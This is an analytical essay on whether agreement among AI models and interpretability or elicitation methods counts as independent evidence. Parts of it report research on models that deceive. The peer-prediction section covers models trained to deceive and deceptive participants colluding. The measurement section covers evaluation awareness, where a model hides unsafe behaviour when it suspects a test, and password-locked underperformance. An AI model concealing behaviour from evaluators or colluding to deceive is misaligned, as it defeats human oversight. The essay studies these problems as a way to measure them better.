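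*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between the models' errors, r, was 0.77. The formula then gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent sources. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models with this correlation.

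That calculation assumes that the models are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the user takes a simple average. It also ignores any bias that is constant across questions, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

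The 0.77 also overstates how much the models have in common. Every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, suppose that half the events happen and that forecasters choose numbers between 0.3 and 0.7 at random. The forecasts then have a variance of 0.013 and the outcomes a variance of 0.25, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.263, or 0.95, although the forecasters share no beliefs about the questions.

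The figure of 1.2 sources therefore indicates fairly well how little averaging reduces the total error, but it does not measure shared flaws. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier research defined errors in the same way. The models' shared bias towards yes is better evidence that they have a flaw in common.

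Human forecasters may share these biases. Across five subjects, the models' biases closely resembled those of people forecasting before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. Five subjects are too few to establish this, but if models do inherit human biases from their training text, the company's engineers would be a less independent check than they seem.

### What pairwise correlation leaves out

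The effective number describes an average, while the company has a set of yes-or-no answers that all agree. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models are wrong together. A small invented example shows why. Two groups of three models each answer four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
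|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both groups, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives three independent sources for each group. Yet the only unanimous answer is right in group A and wrong in group B, while a majority vote is right once in group A and three times in group B.

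Chen also measured joint failure among 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the models gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have been right on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on so few problems, but even the lower end of its 95% range, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

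### Measurements on more capable models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several of 2026's more capable models as judges that choose the better of two responses. These are their results for 400 pairs of responses with known correct choices:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
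| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Five small models, three Gemini models, GPT, Claude and Grok | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models from different developers were more accurate than the small ones but had more strongly correlated errors, which fits the earlier trend. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of the pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of them. When they agree, their shared answer is wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 8% for one judge. If their errors were independent, this would be less than 1%.

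Faulty labels could explain part of the correlation, because when the choice labeled correct is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges that appeared to be 92% accurate would show an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation in their main group of small models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less than that of the best models.

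The capable and small models shared few errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Combining them gave the largest effective number in the table, but their vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone because the small models were often wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a vote.

Their main group provides a little evidence about applying different methods to one model. They questioned each of five small models in two ways: asking directly which response was better, and asking for a rating of each response before the comparison. On one dataset, errors from the two ways of questioning the same model were slightly less correlated than errors from different models. On another, they were more correlated by 0.19. The company therefore can't assume that changing the method is always worse than changing the model,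 but the two methods tested were both prompts and both relied on the model's written answers.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a possible exception to the general pattern. On 62 tasks, a group of models had scores that correlated at about 0.90 on average, but Claude's and Gemini's scores correlated at only 0.12. Because the scores measured the fidelity of the models' responses rather than their correctness, they are only weak evidence that the two models make different factual mistakes.

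### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction seems to offer a way to score answers without correct labels. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models and reports that it can reward honest answers even when a much weaker model does the scoring.

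The method uses several participants and at least one other model, called the expert. The expert first estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then sees another participant's answer and estimates it again. The participant whose answer the expert saw receives the score

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

where the source is that participant and the target is the one whose answer the expert is predicting. If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. Every participant takes both roles in turn. The idea is that an honest and informative answer helps predict what others will write, including their mistakes, since someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

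Qiu and colleagues use a known theorem about when honesty is the best strategy. The theorem assumes that participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how probable each combination of the participants' private answers is. Under that assumption, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when priors differ, provided that there are enough participants and experts and that their priors come from the same population and differ by a bounded amount.

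They also tested the method on 37,079 questions. After training an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, they retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better for this retraining than the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The scores also separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it sees because it can't solve the question alone.

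These results are consistent with the evidence about shared errors, because the theorem defines an honest answer as the participant's own private answer, whether or not it is true. A model that honestly reports a common misconception can earn a high score because its answer helps predict what other models will report. The method needs some dependence between answers. If they were completely unrelated, no answer would help predict another, and no participant could earn a positive score on average.

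The deception experiment worked largely because the model had been accurate before it was trained to deceive. Three of the four participants that supplied answers were also honest. The polling experiments were a harder test of whether models can find the correct answer when most of them get it wrong. Peer prediction did less well on subjects that depend on knowing facts. Its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

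The theorem covers one participant changing its strategy alone, but not several colluding. With one of the experts, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group or more. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, but sometimes failed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Peer prediction might help the company if some of its models recognised the secret password and concealed it while the others reported it. If none recognised it, they could all honestly answer that the function was safe, and each answer would make the others easier to predict.

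## How an AI model differs from a molecule as an object of measurement

### Agreement on a number and agreement on yes or no

The highest of Perrin's thirteen values was 1.25 times the lowest. To see how unlikely that would be by luck, suppose each method had returned a random value somewhere in a range of three powers of ten, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 1.25 covers a fraction w = log₁₀(1.25)/3, or 0.032, of that range. The probability that n independent values all fall within a stretch of width w is

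nwⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)wⁿ

Any of the n values can be the lowest, and the others must then fall within w above it. The second term corrects for cases where the lowest value is less than w from the top of the range. For thirteen values, the probability is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, whereas the probability that five coin tosses all match is 1 in 16.

Three powers of ten is a generous range, because the kinetic theory had already put Avogadro's number between about 40 × 10²² and 120 × 10²². If the values had been spread over only that range, the probability of their agreeing by luck would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is still small enough to rule luck out. The measurements could still share a flaw, and even a 1% chance of that would matter far more than either of these probabilities.

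The company with the suspect program can also rule out luck by asking about many functions. Two methods that guessed at random on 10,000 functions would agree on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so agreement on 6,000 could not be due to chance. But two methods that both responded to a function's length, rather than to weaknesses, would agree at least that often. The company would also have to allow for how rare weaknesses are. If each method independently answered "No" for a random 99% of the functions, they would agree on about 98% without detecting anything.

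Some methods of studying AI models give more detailed answers. Circuit discovery, for example, looks for a circuit, a small part of a model's internal network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied one circuit-discovery tool to GPT-2 small, an early language model analysed as a network of 32,491 connections. Two random circuits of 200 connections each would share about 0.3% of their combined connections. The circuits Mahale found shared 14% on average, about 45 times as much, but the median pair shared only 4%. When there are so many possible answers, two results can agree far more than chance predicts and still be mostly different.

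### What questions with known answers can test

Perrin could test some parts of a method separately, though he could not calibrate the whole method. He checked Stokes's law by counting grains of the same kind that he used to calculate N. The company has to calibrate its methods on one set of functions and use them on another, so it has to assume that methods that work on the first set also work on the second.

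Whether it does depends partly on how the company knows the answers in the first set. If its engineers found them by reading the code, then even a thousand correct answers could not show whether the method detects weaknesses or just predicts the engineers' opinions.

Planted weaknesses are more useful, since the company knows they are there even if its engineers overlook them. Suppose a method that detects weaknesses would find 60% of the planted ones that engineers miss, while a method that predicts engineers' opinions would find 5%. Finding one of these weaknesses would then multiply the odds that the method detects weaknesses, rather than predicts opinions, by 12. But the company can only plant weaknesses that someone there has thought of, and an attacker may think of a different kind.

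Machine-learning developers have a similar problem when they test a model on data they kept out of its training. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, explain that the test estimates future errors well only if future cases resemble the test cases, and that developers usually justify this assumption from their knowledge of the subject. They describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly from irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Another model matched specialists at diagnosing an eye disease, but in clinics in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor.

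The clinics could see that the second model had failed, and doctors can eventually discover a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia. But if an elicitation method wrongly reports that a function is safe, the company may not find out until somebody attacks the program. For similar reasons, Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that a high proportion of correct outputs is not enough for trust, since a model may rely on the wrong features. On this account, trust depends on whether users are in a position to know that the outputs are correct.

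A few independently checked answers can still make agreement easier to interpret. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study in which several language models classified claims in research papers. The researchers treated agreement among the models only as a check on consistency, because the models had learned from overlapping text. People also judged about 25 of the claims, which partly checked whether the models were right, but this helps only if those claims are similar to the rest.

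Calibration is more useful for exposing bad methods, since the company can reasonably discard any that fail on answerable questions.

### When the model responds to the test

Measuring a physical object can change it. Fixatives produced mesosomes in bacteria, and the wall of Perrin's cell slowed the grains he was watching. But Perrin's aim of calculating Avogadro's number had no effect on how the grains moved, whereas people often behave differently when they know someone is studying or judging them. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of loan applicants who make small transactions to raise their credit scores.

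A language model might also respond to signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so passing the test may be evidence of deception. Navaie cites earlier research on models that feign good behaviour but does not measure how often they do so. The argument goes a little too far, because a pass is evidence of deception only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones.

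Anthropic trained a password-locked model to do maths badly unless the prompt contained a password. This shows that training can make a model's performance depend on a cue, and a sign that the model is being tested could work as a similar cue. Because Anthropic produced this behaviour deliberately, the example doesn't show that it is common.

Evaluation awareness could be a flaw common to many methods, because the company calibrates all of them using tests. Suppose the model recognises 80% of the planted weaknesses as tests, perhaps because the code looks artificial, and reports 95% of these, but reports only 40% of weaknesses when it does not suspect a test. The company would measure a success rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%, or 84%, but the rate in ordinary use would be 40%. For the same reason, direct questions, debate and honesty training could all look better than they are.

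A probe could help detect a weakness that the model represents in its activations, even if its replies conceal it. But if the company trained the probe on activations from tests that the model recognised as tests, the probe might have learned a pattern that appears only during tests.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness gives the company a way to check for this. They call the thing that should stay stable the target, T, and the thing that changes the modifier, M. The target is robust if

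d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

D is the range of changes considered, "do" means deliberately making a change, d measures how much the target differs as a result, and α is the largest acceptable difference. The target could be the share of planted weaknesses that the model reports, and the modifier could be how obviously artificial the code looks. If α is 5 percentage points, a fall in that share from 95% to 40% fails the test. The company would need to successfully remove the signs of testing, and it might not know which signs the model had noticed.

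Freiesleben and Grote contrast this kind of robustness with triangulation in science. Scientists compare several models to find what they have in common, while machine-learning researchers usually test one model under varied conditions. When these researchers have several models, they tend to combine them to improve predictions instead of studying what the models share.

Their definition usefully requires people to say what they varied and how far. But it treats every change in D equally, so if the modifier is the choice of method and the company tolerates no difference, one method that gives a different result is enough to rule out robustness. In the shared-flaw calculation, by contrast, nine yeses and one no were much stronger evidence than ten yeses. Freiesleben and Grote also recognise that stability can be a bad sign. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image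 that seem to have influenced a classification, stayed surprisingly similar when researchers changed the model the maps were supposed to explain.

### Explanation methods that disagree

Saliency maps are among the methods that score each input's contribution to a prediction. A bank could use such a method to find out whether salary or a past bankruptcy led a model to refuse a loan. The bank usually has no ground truth to check the explanation against, so it may compare several methods.

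Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and also found frequent disagreement. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

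Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that many of these methods calculate different things, so there is often no single correct explanation for them to agree on. For example, suppose a loan model uses only salary, but applicants' tax payments rise exactly in line with their salaries. One method tests whether the prediction changes when an applicant's tax figure is replaced with another applicant's. It doesn't, so the method gives tax no credit. Another method measures how well each known fact predicts the model's output. It splits the credit equally between salary and tax, because knowing the tax reveals the salary. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreements to how methods treat missing features and interactions between features, and looks for groups of cases where the explanations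 do agree.

Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices with their results. *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) partly accepts the view that we should expect disagreement, but also concludes that researchers should use several methods. If methods measure different things, a result from one method cannot show that explanations are stable in general.

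The reply is less helpful for elicitation. A probe and a debate may also measure different things, such as what the model represents and what it can defend in an argument. But the company wants to know whether a function contains a weakness, so if one method answers "Yes" and the other "No", one of them is wrong.

Even comparisons between explanation methods have given conflicting results. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the closest match between two methods that alter the input. Krishna and colleagues had instead found more agreement among methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. For many pairs, agreement also rose as the researchers compared longer lists of important features. Chance alone guarantees some increase, because two random sets of five features out of ten share half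 their features on average, while two random choices of one feature match only a tenth of the time.

### Criteria for a robust explanation

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two criteria for trusting explanations of AI models. First, each explanation method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different cases. Second, among the methods that meet this criterion, those with the same purpose should agree about the same case, but one method's explanation of a case should not match another method's explanation of a very different case.

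Each method must be tested individually because methods can agree for a bad reason. In one experiment that Schuster and Boge describe, several kinds of saliency map looked much the same for a trained network as for an untrained one with random settings. Such maps cannot explain what the network has learned, so agreement between them would be worthless. Schuster and Boge also cite a case where two radically different predictions received nearly identical maps.

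Comparing methods requires converting one method's output into the form of another's. Schuster and Boge think this is usually possible, though not trivial. It may be harder for methods that study a model's internal mechanisms, which, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), use incompatible measures of success.

These criteria are useful for rejecting methods, but they would be weak if the company applied them to yes-or-no answers. Different functions often have the same correct answer, so the company could not require a different answer for each one. Schuster and Boge allow a looser version in which different cases rarely get the same explanation. But if half the functions had weaknesses, even two perfect methods would give matching answers to two randomly chosen functions half the time. A rule loose enough to accept them would also accept two methods whose answers both depended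 on the functions' length.

Schuster and Boge call their study purely conceptual. They say that existing research shows only that failing their criteria undermines trust, and they leave later experiments to measure how often explanations that pass are correct. Researchers would have to run those experiments on cases where they already know the correct explanation, so the results would have the same limits as any other calibration.

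### The "triangulated" grade

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, comes closest to the philosophers' idea of robustness. Its *Verdicts* sets out five grades, the fourth of which is "triangulated". For this grade, a claim needs support from at least two methods that do not fail in the same way. Researchers must also report how much the methods' circuits overlap and confirm at least two predictions by different methods.

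Researchers often replace some of a model's activations and observe how its output changes. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* classes agreement between two slightly different versions of this procedure as closer to replication than to triangulation, because both versions make the same assumption about what the replacement does. A claim loses the Tier 4 grade if someone discovers that the methods supporting it share a hidden assumption.

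Its best candidate for the grade is induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" has already appeared, they make "B" more likely after the next "A". Researchers have studied them by examining the model's weights, tracking what they attend to, following their development during training, and removing them to see what the model can no longer do. These methods have clearly different weaknesses, and researchers can compare the results with behaviour they can observe directly.

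The scheme is still unsettled. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* places "triangulated" below the grade "mechanistically supported", while the verdicts page places it above. The two pages also differ on whether any published claim has reached the highest grade. The framework uses "calibration" to mean comparison with a published result on the same task, but that result is ground truth only if someone has established it independently.

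Mahale's experiment suggests that the grade would be hard to earn for other claims. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with the right name. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings for one tool, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers of the model were responsible and how large the circuit was. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The early layers were responsible according to the most common statement, and the late layers according to the second most common.

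Some of that disagreement was only about the size of the circuit. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers were responsible, the answers still differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of equal size differed more often, so the tool did better than chance. Mahale also found almost no correlation in function between the circuits, which is evidence against the possibility that they look different but do the same job. The experiment covered one small model and one task, so larger models may give different results.

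Mechanistic Validity gives another example of triangulation from this same task, the circuit components that a manual analysis and two automated methods all identified. Mahale's result does not refute this, because Mahale counted individual connections and varied only one tool. But the set of components common to every circuit can shrink but not grow as researchers add circuits. They need a rule for which circuits to include before they report what the circuits have in common, or they could select the ones that happen to agree.

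To award the grade, a reviewer would also need to know what each method assumes. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Both samples were small, and only one person classified the papers in each, so they give only a rough idea of how common these omissions are.
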